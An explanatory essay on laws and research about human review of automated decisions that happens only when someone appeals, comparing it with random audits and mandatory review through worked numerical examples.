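# Human Review of AI Decisions Only on Request: What It Covers and What It Misses

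## How human review on request works and which laws rely on it

Software now decides many things about people without an employee or official looking at the case, such as whether a shop offers credit, whether a post stays online, or whether a tax office accepts a return as filed. Some of this software uses machine learning, and some applies fixed cut-offs that a person set years ago. In many organisations that use it, a person examines a decision only if someone affected appeals or reports it. Otherwise, the software's decision stands. Several of the main laws on automated decisions rely on the same arrangement. It keeps costs low because staff spend time only on disputed cases, but it leaves undisputed mistakes uncorrected.

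### What happens after a refusal

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who applies for a store's credit card at the till, at a sales associate's invitation, and is refused after software checks their details. The document is an August draft that fills in the details of the state's new law on automated decisions. The Department has since revised it, so some particulars may differ in the final rules. Several steps lie between the refusal and any correction, and a case can end at each one.

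A shopper refused at a till learns of the decision at once, but other people may not. If a program sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500 when others paid as little as $1,500 for the same size of flat, the tenant has no obvious reason to suspect that there was a decision to dispute. The Colorado draft requires the company to send a written notice within 30 days, by two channels if it has two, describing what the software did, although a message sent to the last known address counts as delivered even if nobody opens it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most people in the EU discover an automated decision by using their right to see the data an organisation holds on them, but this only works for people who already suspect something.

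Knowing about a refusal is of little use without knowing the reason. Under the Colorado draft, a company cannot simply cite its internal standards, but it can comply by stating that a credit score of 580 meant automatic denial, because a person can check that number. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's summary of a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the Department in October 2026, illustrates the difference with a job application. An applicant told that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one told that the record shows four months of relevant experience against a required twelve can look for the missing months or argue that the employer misapplied the criterion.

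Sometimes the organisation cannot supply the reason for a decision. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's statistical model to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts, but the company treated its method as a trade secret. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how twelve teachers and their union sued and won because the teachers had too little information to challenge the result.

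The person must then make the request, and many of the obstacles are procedural, such as a deadline, a form or proof of identity. Under the Colorado draft, companies would have to offer at least two ways to submit a request, at any hour and in few steps, and could not charge for the identity check. A company could decline the request if it still could not confirm who was asking. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which some social media users did not appeal at all because they expected no reply.

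In the store-card example, a human reviewer checks that the software worked as designed, sees that the shopper's credit score fell below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft explicitly states that the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. So if the score itself is wrong, for example because a credit bureau mixed up two people, the reviewer will not catch the mistake. The shopper would have to use a separate right to correct the data, after which the company can be required to run the decision again.

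In a contrasting example from the draft, a landlord declines to renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant will not pay, partly based on past violations of the rental agreement. The tenant replies with proof that an investigation had cleared them of some of those violations. The reviewer has to weigh this evidence, since running the same software on the same record would change nothing. The kind of review people get therefore depends a good deal on what they can put in the request. Reviewers can also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. The draft calls for a reviewer who did not make the original decision, whenever feasible, and bars automated decision tools from assisting in the review.

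A successful review can come too late to help. The company has 45 days to answer, and under the draft it must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime "where possible". That is probably good enough for someone refused a credit card, but it may not be for someone refused a flat, because another tenant could have moved in by day 45.

Finally, whoever runs the software can treat a reversal as a one-off error or as a sign of a wider fault. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), favours the second reading. Its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to track the results of reviews, because reviewers who regularly change decisions may have found a fault in the system. In a variant of the Colorado draft's lease example, the tenant's record is clean and correct, the reviewer audits the software, and if it malfunctioned,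 the company can fix it and decide again. That helps the tenant who asked, but the example does not address others whom the same fault may have affected. Lyons and colleagues doubt that individual challenges will reliably expose problems such as discriminatory bias in a model, and think an audit may suit the job better.

A wrong refusal is corrected only if the case gets through every step, so the losses multiply. In an invented example, suppose eight in ten wrongly refused people learn of the decision, eight in ten of those understand it well enough to object, and eight in ten of those ask for a review in time. Then 51% reach a reviewer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the reviewer spots eight in ten of the mistakes, 41% of the original group get the right answer. The process misses more than half of the errors even though no single step is bad.

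### Terms and measures

In review on request, a human examines an automated decision only after an affected person appeals or flags it. In a random audit, a human re-examines decisions chosen at random, whether or not anyone complained. In mandatory review, a human must examine every decision of a given kind, usually before it takes effect. An organisation can use all three at once, on the same decisions or different ones.

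An adverse decision, such as a removal, denial, debt or refusal, goes against the person concerned. That person has a reason to appeal and usually some kind of notice to appeal against. Software also makes mistakes in people's favor, such as approving a loan it should have refused or leaving a threat online. The borrower and the person who posted the threat have no reason to complain. Other people bear the harm, and they can respond with a flag, which is a user's report that content or an AI output is harmful or wrong. People who flag often don't know of any earlier decision. They have received no reasons for one and may have no right to an answer. Readers can therefore learn little from appeal figures about what a system wrongly allowed, or from flag figures about what it wrongly blocked.

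An invented case illustrates the measures. A lender's software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Two hundred applicants ask for review, and staff examine all 200 decisions, of which 120 are wrong. The reviewers notice and change 100 of the 120 wrong decisions and leave all the others unchanged.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of all decisions of a kind that are wrong under the rules that apply to them | 1,000 of 10,000, or 10% |
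| Request rate | Share of decisions for which someone asks for review | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
| Overturn rate | Share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes | 100 of 200, or 50% |
| Coverage of decisions | Share of all decisions that a human reviews | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
| Coverage of errors | Share of wrong decisions that a human reviews | 120 of 1,000, or 12% |

The request rate and coverage of decisions are equal here only because the lender reviewed every request. If it had rejected half of them as late or unverified, coverage of decisions would have fallen to 1%. Coverage of errors includes every wrong decision that a human reviewed, even the 20 that reviewers failed to catch.

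Requests in this example find errors better than random selection would. A random audit of 200 cases would contain about 20 wrong decisions, or 2% of all the wrong decisions. But the audit would let the lender estimate its overall error rate, which is about 10%. The lender cannot get this estimate from the overturn rate among requests, which is 50%, because cases sent for review differ from those that are not. This distortion is called a selection effect.

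Suppose 400 of the 1,000 errors were loans the software wrongly approved. Even if every wrongly refused applicant appealed, appeals could cover at most 60% of the errors.

### Laws that wait for a request

The best-known right to a human reviewer is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Rijo lists three situations in which an organisation may still make such decisions: it needs the decision for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. For contract and consent, Article 22(3) requires that the person can at least have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. It does not require the organisation to have a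 human look at a case until the person asks. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute must include its own safeguards, and national legislators have chosen quite different ones.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the early steps. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that a bureau that only calculates a score may itself be making an automated decision if the lender or landlord who receives the score relies heavily on it. Article 22 then covers the bureau as well as the lender. In February 2025, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or court instead of just refusing to answer.

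Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it no longer applies once a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, and the person affected loses the right to demand human review. The EU's data protection authorities do not count someone who routinely approves the system's output as taking a meaningful part. Still, a company can avoid review on request by giving a person a real role in the decision beforehand.

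The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the same decision. More decisions would then rest on the safeguards alone. In March 2026, however, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the new Article 22. The member states settled their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies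 until those talks produce a law.

Britain has made a change much like the one the Commission wanted. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. They permit significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It must act on a request within one month, or three if the case is complex.

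The ICO is unusually explicit that the affected person must be the one who starts the review. It distinguishes human involvement, which is a person's part in making the decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards and on request. It says spot checks do not satisfy the safeguard, because the affected person does not start them. This seems to be a correct reading of the statute. A British lender could therefore audit a thousand random refusals a month and still be in breach if it ignored requests for review. A lender that answered every request would meet this particular duty even if it audited nothing. The ICO also advises monitoring review outcomes, but this covers only the cases that people bring.

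The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets separate rules for online platforms. Article 20 requires platforms, except those run by the smallest firms, to provide a free electronic complaints system and keep it open for at least six months after each decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, and platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone, but this does not guarantee that a human will decide each case. Unlike the GDPR, Article 20 also lets people complain when a platform leaves up content they reported as illegal, in the same way as users whose posts were taken down. Under Article 21, both kinds of complainant can take the dispute to a certified outside settlement body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform.

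In the United States, two state regimes start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's privacy regulations give businesses two options when they use automated technology for a significant decision. They can let people opt out in advance and have the decision made another way, or they can offer an appeal afterwards to a human with authority to overturn the result. For a large operation the appeal is presumably cheaper, since it involves only people who lost and then complained. Some uses are exempt from both requirements, such as software that only assesses whether applicants can do a job or a course, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

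California's rules also apply only where no human was involved in the decision. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Small businesses mostly fall outside the rules.

Colorado's law goes further, covering technology that makes, guides or assists a consequential decision if the output materially influences the result. It applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. A person there can therefore ask for another human review of a decision in which humans already took part. In one example from the August draft, software recommended against a promotion and two employees then checked it.

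The statute, SB 26-189, replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped several requirements, including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. Those duties would have applied whether or not anyone complained. The new law relies much more on notifying people after an adverse outcome and on what they do next.

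Even then, the right to review holds only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, whether that harm is reversible, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company carries the burden of proof. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need, such as housing.

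How much of this will survive is uncertain. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as both the deadline for final rules and the date the law takes effect. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In comments for that hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with power to override, and that the revised draft still requires more. The Chamber also wants the law to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs set by humans. If the Department agreed, a refusal like the one at the till,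 where a score fell below a threshold, might carry no right to review.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act. I would not rely on that report, because the Attorney General's page mentions no suspension, and the cover letter to the October draft, as Crenshaw quotes it, promises to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

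### Laws that start the review some other way

Under California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision first, even if the worker does not ask for a review. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the reviewer checks the system's output against personnel files, work product, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not act on the output if this evidence does not support it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

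SB 947 requires a human to review the software's output every time, rather than just giving supervisors the power to step in. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay, cites a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, but under SB 947 that would no longer be enough. The same essay gives the law's starting date as 1 July 2027 and the penalty as up to $500 per violation, and notes that workers cannot sue under it. Workers receive a notice afterwards stating that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output.

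The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as ride-hailing and delivery services, splits decisions by severity. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful. For other important decisions, such as a refusal to pay for a job, Article 11 requires a review only if the worker asks for one. The platform must explain the decision and reply in writing to a review request within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The split makes sense if a driver locked out of an app suffers at once and a disputed payment can wait two weeks.

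German tax law requires officials to examine some returns without waiting for the taxpayer to ask. Tax offices may issue fully automated assessments, using risk-management software to pick out returns that need a closer look. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires this software to select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must also examine the returns that the software marks as risky, and they must be free to select further cases themselves. The authorities must regularly check that the software works properly.

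If the risk filter never flags a certain kind of mistake, only a randomly selected case or an alert official will bring it to light. Taxpayers can also write in a free-text field on the return, which sends that part of the case to an official, and they have a month to object to an assessment. However, the Code sets no standard for how many random cases are enough, and it bars the authorities from publishing details that could endanger even-handed taxation, so outsiders cannot work out how much the random checks cover.

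Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities automate decisions, but a decision addressed to an individual qualifies only if that person can seek a free administrative review. The authority may not automate the review, so a human handles it. The usual time limit is 30 days, and the authority must disclose in the decision that it was automated. The review condition does not apply when the authority grants what the person asked for and nobody else is a party. This exception fits the idea that only the losing side needs a remedy, and it leaves wrong approvals to other controls.

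Finland also limits what an authority may automate. The software must follow rules that officials wrote in advance, and an official must assess anything that calls for case-by-case judgement. A system that learns its own criteria from data would not qualify, so Finnish experience will be more useful for understanding review of rule-based software than review of machine learning.

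## What requests for review can and cannot reveal about errors

Under laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation can wait for someone to complain before a human reviews a decision. Whether that is sensible depends on how well complaints identify mistakes. Political scientists and economists studied this question long before software made many such decisions. They wrote mostly about legislatures and courts, but much of their reasoning also applies to automated decisions.

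### The case for waiting for complaints

The US Congress gives federal agencies a great deal of power and cannot inspect most of what they do. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one group of scholars who concluded that this amounts to giving up control. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, had already argued that Congress keeps watch in a way that takes less effort than direct inspection. They distinguished "police patrol" from "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In fire alarm oversight, legislators set up a system in which citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and legislators step in when someone complains.

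Review on request depends on people affected by a decision noticing a possible error and asking for a review, so it can miss errors they cannot see. A random audit can find some of these errors because it samples decisions whether or not anyone has complained.

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, made a similar argument for appeals against court decisions. The losing side often knows whether the court got something wrong. An appeals system uses that knowledge at low cost, because the higher court hears only the cases that losers bring to it. Making every trial more careful instead would cost extra even in the many trials that would have ended correctly anyway.

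That comparison is probably less favourable to appeals when software makes the first decision. A court system must pay for more careful judging in every trial, while a company that corrects a faulty cut-off pays once and gets better decisions from then on. But the company must first discover the fault, and complaints are one way to do so.

### When only the wronged appeal

Shavell's argument works best if people with a wrong decision appeal and people with a correct one do not. It is possible to write down when this happens. Let G be what a refused applicant would gain from a reversal, and c the cost of asking for one in money, time and trouble. Reviewers reverse a wrong refusal with probability q and a correct refusal with a smaller probability r. A wronged applicant can then expect to gain qG from asking, and a correctly refused applicant can expect rG. People ask if the expected gain exceeds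 the cost, so only the wronged ask when

rG < c < qG.

In *Reply to a Comment* (1996), Shavell gives the same condition in different letters.

Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the correct ones. Before the cost of asking, a wrongly refused applicant gains $800 on average from a review, and a correctly refused applicant gains $100. If asking costs $200, only wrongly refused applicants ask, and reviewers spend no time on correct decisions. If asking costs $50, everyone asks. Shavell's remedy is a fee, and a fee of $150 would raise the cost to $200, so only wrongly refused applicants would ask. If asking costs $900, nobody asks, and the remedy is a subsidy of about $700.

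Organizations often cannot charge people for requesting review of an automated decision. Complaints under the Digital Services Act, for example, are free and may take a user a minute, so a platform should expect many complaints about correct decisions.

A more serious problem is that people may not know whether they were wronged. Applicants who cannot tell have to rely on the overall share of refusals that are wrong. If one refusal in ten is wrong, the expected gain from asking for review is 0.1 × $800 + 0.9 × $100, or $170. That is less than the $200 cost, so nobody asks. If one in five is wrong, the expected gain is $240 and everybody asks. The requests do not separate wrong refusals from correct ones in either case. This is the strongest reason to give people specific grounds for a decision, because they then do not have to guess whether it was wrong.

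The cost of asking for review also differs between people. Someone who would lose two days' pay and need a translator might face a cost of $900, while a neighbour faces $200. A $700 subsidy would lead the first person to ask after a wrong refusal, but a neighbour who also received it would gain $500 just by asking, and so would ask even after a correct refusal. With these numbers, a single fee or subsidy can get everyone to ask after wrong refusals and not after correct ones only if people's costs lie within $700 of each other, which is the difference between the expected gains from asking in the two cases. Surveys and experiments on who asks for review show how far people's actual behaviour is from this pattern.

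Small errors can go unchallenged even when people know about them. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, shows that an official can deviate from the right decision by up to the cost of an appeal without prompting one. If the right payment is $500 and an appeal costs $60, a payment of $440 will stand. If software underpaid 50,000 people by $50 each, they would lose $2.5 million in total, but none of them would gain by spending $60 on an appeal.

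The sorting of wronged people from correctly refused ones may also break down. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, pointed out that if only wronged people appeal, a rational judge should conclude that every appeal is justified and grant it. Correctly refused people would then appeal as well. Shavell replied that appeals judges decide on what happened at the trial and draw no conclusion from the appeal itself. The teachers of civil procedure whom Shavell consulted agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. This is a fair answer for courts, but it is less convincing for a company's complaints staff, who may have a queue to clear and may find it quickest to reverse every decision that people complain about.

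The possibility of an appeal can also improve decisions even when nobody appeals. In the simplest version of Shavell's 2006 model, officials can foresee which decisions would lead to an appeal and avoid them, so no appeals take place and the system costs nothing to run. Random monitoring works only if somebody carries out checks. If a bad decision is worth $100 to an official and the authority checks one decision in ten, the penalty has to exceed $900 to deter it, because the official keeps the $100 nine times in ten and pays the penalty once. Shavell describes the appeals process as "monitoring from below by an informed party", but he does not conclude that it is always better than random monitoring. When officials cannot predict who will appeal, some people do appeal, and the system may cost more than it is worth.

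A low number of requests is hard to interpret. The prospect of review may be keeping decisions accurate, or people may not know how to ask for it. Any deterrent effect depends on whether reversals matter to the people who choose the software's settings, because the software cannot itself be deterred.

### One appeal record and two error rates

Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 adverse decisions in a year. People appeal 2,600 of them, and reviewers overturn 800, an overturn rate of 31%. Assume also that these reviewers, unlike those in the benefit example, overturn every wrong decision they see and no correct one.

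The same appeal records could come from an error rate of 10% or 2%. If the rate is 10%, the agency made 10,000 wrong decisions, and 8% of the people who received one appealed. If it is 2%, the agency made 2,000 wrong decisions, and 40% of the people who received one appealed. Either way, reviewers see 800 wrong decisions and 1,800 correct ones.

The appeals are consistent with any error rate that gives 0.8% when multiplied by the share of wronged people who appeal. The rate could be as low as 0.8%, if every wronged person appealed, or as high as 98.2%, because only the 1,800 decisions that reviewers upheld are known to be correct. A rate near the top of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence other than the appeals.

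A spokesperson for the agency might say that fewer than 1% of its decisions turned out to be wrong, and a critic might say that 31% did. Both would be misusing a correct figure, because the spokesperson would be assuming that every decision nobody appealed was correct, and the critic that the appealed decisions were representative of all decisions.

A falling overturn rate also does not necessarily mean that decisions are improving. Suppose the agency introduces a simpler appeal form, and appeals against correct decisions double to 3,600 while appeals against wrong decisions stay at 800. The overturn rate drops from 31% to 18%, although the software makes as many mistakes as before.

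A random audit can distinguish a 10% error rate from a 2% rate with little work. Reviewers who examine 400 of the 100,000 decisions would find about 40 errors if the rate is 10% and about 8 if it is 2%. The count will vary by chance, but in roughly 95 audits out of 100 it would fall between 28 and 52 in the first case and between 3 and 14 in the second. Once the agency knows the error rate, it can also work out its coverage of errors, which is 8% if the error rate is 10% and 40% if it is 2%.

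In *Auditing Executive Discretion*, Cuellar (2006) proposed audits of this kind for decisions by US officials that courts review lightly or not at all, such as whose assets to freeze. He argues that an auditor can study each case in a small sample thoroughly, whereas a court that decides to look harder at one type of decision must do so in every such case, which soon becomes expensive. Audits also avoid the distortion that he says can come from looking only at the decisions people litigate.

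A small audit corrects few errors, though, because it covers only 0.4% of the decisions and therefore about 0.4% of the errors. A larger audit would still find fewer errors per review than appeals do. The 2,600 appeals found 800 errors, while the same number of random reviews would find about 260 if the error rate is 10% and only about 52 if it is 2%. To find 800 errors, reviewers would have to examine 8,000 random decisions at the 10% rate and 40,000 at the 2% rate.

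The agency could also have a human check all 100,000 decisions before they take effect. Automation bias makes it hard to keep assuming that these reviewers are accurate, so suppose they catch half of the errors and change no correct decisions.

| Method | Human reviews | Errors found if 10% of decisions are wrong | Errors found if 2% of decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 2,600 | 800 of 10,000 | 800 of 2,000 |
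| Random audit | 400 | about 40 | about 8 |
| Random audit, as many reviews as appeals | 2,600 | about 260 | about 52 |
| Mandatory review, half of errors caught | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

If the error rate is 10%, mandatory review corrects 4,200 more errors than appeals do, which might well justify the additional 97,400 reviews. If the error rate is 2%, the same additional work corrects only 200 more. At that rate, if reviewers caught a third of the errors instead of half, mandatory review would correct fewer errors than appeals. Under these assumptions, mandatory review corrects more errors than appeals only if the share of errors that reviewers catch is larger than the share of wronged people who appeal. The agency cannot tell from the appeals alone which situation it is in, so it would need the audit of 400 to decide whether mandatory review is worth paying for.

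Mandatory review can prevent harm that an appeal would come too late to undo, an advantage the table leaves out. It can also be combined with appeals. If 8% of the people affected by the remaining 5,000 errors appealed, reviewers would correct another 400.

### Why the cases that people appeal mislead

Medical statisticians call this problem selective verification. Doctors measure a screening test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy. But they mostly order biopsies for patients who test positive, so they learn much more about the test's false alarms than about the cases it missed.

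Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test detects 80 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone who tests positive but only one in ten of those who test negative. They confirm the 80 cases the test detected and find just 2 of the 20 it missed. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test seems to have detected 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, although it really detected 80%.

*Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for this. In the example, each patient who had a biopsy after a negative result stands for ten patients with negative results, so the two missed cases become twenty. The correction works if doctors choose patients for the biopsy at random or using recorded information, such as the test result or a symptom. Appeals rarely meet that condition, because people decide to appeal partly based on things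 only they know, such as whether they really missed the payment that the software held against them. A statistician who adjusts for an appellant's age or region still can't adjust for this unrecorded knowledge.

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were correct. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who decide whether a defendant may go home before trial. Everyone can later see whether a released defendant came back to court, but nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have. Similarly, a lender never sees whether the people it refuses would have repaid. A human who reviews such a refusal can check whether the software followed the lender's rules, but not whether the applicant was a good risk.

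Researchers can't observe how jailed people would have behaved if released, but some judges release more people than others. If judges receive similar cases, the additional people released by lenient judges give some idea of how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. An agency could try something similar with appeals by sending a simpler form to randomly chosen people and seeing how many more errors came to light. This would help it learn about errors affecting people who appeal when it is easy, but not about those affecting people who never appeal.

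Legal disputes involve another kind of selection because both sides influence which cases continue. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the parties usually settle when they can see who would win, so most cases that reach trial are close. If both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly well, plaintiffs should win about half of the trials. This holds whether the law is strict or lenient, and whether or not most plaintiffs in the wider pool of disputes had a good case.

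There is no reason to expect the same 50% in reviews of automated decisions, because the software does not negotiate a settlement and usually only the affected person decides whether to go on. But people do consider their chances of success when deciding what to dispute, and that can hide a change in the quality of decisions. Suppose the agency in the earlier example halves its errors, and people hear that appeals have become harder to win. The next year, they might appeal 400 wrong decisions and 900 correct ones, and the overturn rate would still be 31%.

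### A minimum that holds whoever appeals

These problems make it hard to estimate an error rate from appeals, but successful appeals still set a minimum for it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper by three Meta employees, shows this for software that removes posts. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, it concedes that the removal was wrong, so there must be at least as many wrong removals as reversals.

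Reversals on appeal give a lower bound on errors no matter who appeals. If only confident or angry users appeal, there will be fewer reversals and the bound will be lower, but it will still hold. It also holds if reversals are counted while appeals are still coming in. Appeal records can also be used to estimate the share of wrong removals that nobody appeals, an approach Agarwal and colleagues attribute to Schwemer (2024). They avoid that estimate because it would require knowledge about the people who don't appeal.

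The floor does depend on some conditions about the records:

- Every reversal belongs to the batch of removals in question. A reversal this month of a removal from last year does not count towards this month's removals.
- The platform counts each removal only once.
- The second reviewer sees the same evidence as the software did, and applies the same version of the policy with the same strictness.
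- A reversal means that the removal broke the platform's own policy. "Wrong" here does not mean unfair or unlawful.

Comparing the floor with a target also requires that the platform set the target before it knew the results and that the target apply to this batch.

In one example, a platform removes a million posts and aims for at most 3% of removals to be wrong, which allows 30,000 errors. It later reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, so no audit is needed to show that the platform missed its target.

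The platform could object that some reversals did not correct errors, perhaps because staff restored a post as a goodwill gesture or the user supplied new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a share of the reversals. The platform still missed its target if more than 30,000 of the 47,000 reversals corrected errors, so the objection succeeds only if at least 17,000 (36.2%) did not.

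In the example of the 100,000 decisions, the floor on the error rate is 0.8%. If the agency had promised an error rate of at most 0.5%, it would have broken that promise, unless at least 37.5% of the 800 reversals were undeserved. If it had promised 1%, the appeals would not contradict it, although the true rate might be 2% or 10%. Appeals can therefore show that a platform or agency broke its promise, but not that it kept it. When few decisions can be appealed, they may be unable to show even a broken promise. If a platform lets users appeal only 2% of its removals, for example, reversals can never show that more than 3% were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative and to state their threshold beforehand.

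The method does give early warnings. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals would pass 30,000 when about 64% of them had come in, and one heading for 150,000 would pass 30,000 when 20% had come in.

Reports from users similarly set a minimum on how much the software misses. Suppose the platform removes a million posts automatically and another 140,000 after users flag them and staff agree. Even if all the automatic removals were correct, the software caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%, so it could not have met a target of 95%. This calculation has a stricter condition than the one for appeals, because the million must include every post of this kind that the platform removes by any other route. If a separate team also removes such posts and the platform leaves them out of the count, the calculated percentage will be too low.

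Agarwal and colleagues report that they first combined the two sources in a check that raises an alarm if there are more reversals than the audit suggests there could be errors. They found that it does not work. If the software gets worse and the audit correctly detects this, the audit's upper limit for the number of errors rises along with the errors themselves, so the alarm does not go off. If the alarm does go off, the likely explanation is a fault in the audit or the records. The alarm can therefore help find such faults, but it does not measure how well the platform moderates.

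A method that ecologists use to count animals is also unsuitable for estimating how many errors a platform makes. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, an ecologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught carry a mark, the pond holds about 500. A platform could treat successful appeals as the first catch and the errors found in an audit as the second. But the method works only if all errors are about equally easy to catch and being in one catch does not make an error more likely to be in the other. Obviously wrong removals break both conditions, because users are more likely to appeal them and auditors are more likely to recognise them.

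Suppose that 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 errors are obvious and 8,000 are subtle, and that people appeal 28% of the obvious ones and 3% of the subtle ones, which again makes 800. Suppose also that auditors recognise every obvious error but only a quarter of the subtle ones. In a sample of 400 decisions, they would find about 16 errors, of which two or three would also be among the successful appeals. Using the average expected counts, the ecologist's formula gives about 5,200 errors, roughly half of the real number. The estimate also varies widely by chance, from 6,400 if two errors appear in both the audit and the successful appeals to about 4,300 if three do. If the auditors were accurate, the audit alone would give a better estimate.

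The lower bound can also mislead, because a platform that grants fewer appeals will have fewer reversals and look better without having corrected anything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that a falling number of reversals always needs an explanation. They also find that the Digital Services Act gives outsiders little to test, because it requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to commit to a target in advance. The Act does not define accuracy either, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. Appeals could not provide an independent check on that figure, because it would be calculated from them.

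The paper is theoretical and contains no data, so it leaves open whether platforms can match each reversal to the right batch of removals, how many reversals are undeserved, and whether companies have targets set independently of their appeal figures. If reversals usually fall well below the targets, the test will be valid but of little use.

### Errors that requests do not reach

Some errors go unreported even when appealing is easy and free, most obviously mistakes in a person's favour. Suppose that, besides its 100,000 refusals, the agency's software approves 300,000 applications, and 5% of the approvals are wrong. No applicant has a reason to report any of these 15,000 errors, which is more than in either version of the example. Shavell's 2006 model covers this situation, which he illustrates with social security benefits and promotions at work. When only one side can appeal, the threat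 of an appeal does not restrain decisions that favour that side.

Complaints can even lead officials to approve requests they should refuse. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, argues that officials whose superiors watch for complaints have a reason to give people what they ask for. In this model, agencies respond by ignoring some justified complaints, delaying decisions and biasing their checks against the public. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, is more favourable to complaints where clients want the same thing as the organisation, as when a shop and its customer both want a parcel to arrive. Complaints can make matters worse where the two want different things, as with a benefits office and an ineligible claimant. Developers could cause the same problem if they adjusted software to reduce the number of successful appeals, because the easiest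 way to do that is to refuse hardly anyone. A random audit would reveal the resulting errors only if it covered approvals as well as refusals.

Other errors harm someone without anybody noticing. An employer's software may misread the dates on a CV and rank the applicant sixtieth instead of third. The applicant gets a standard rejection, and the employer is satisfied with the people it interviewed. A more specific rejection notice might help the applicant spot the error. Otherwise, someone has to compare the CV with the software's reading of it, which a random audit does even when nobody suspects a mistake.

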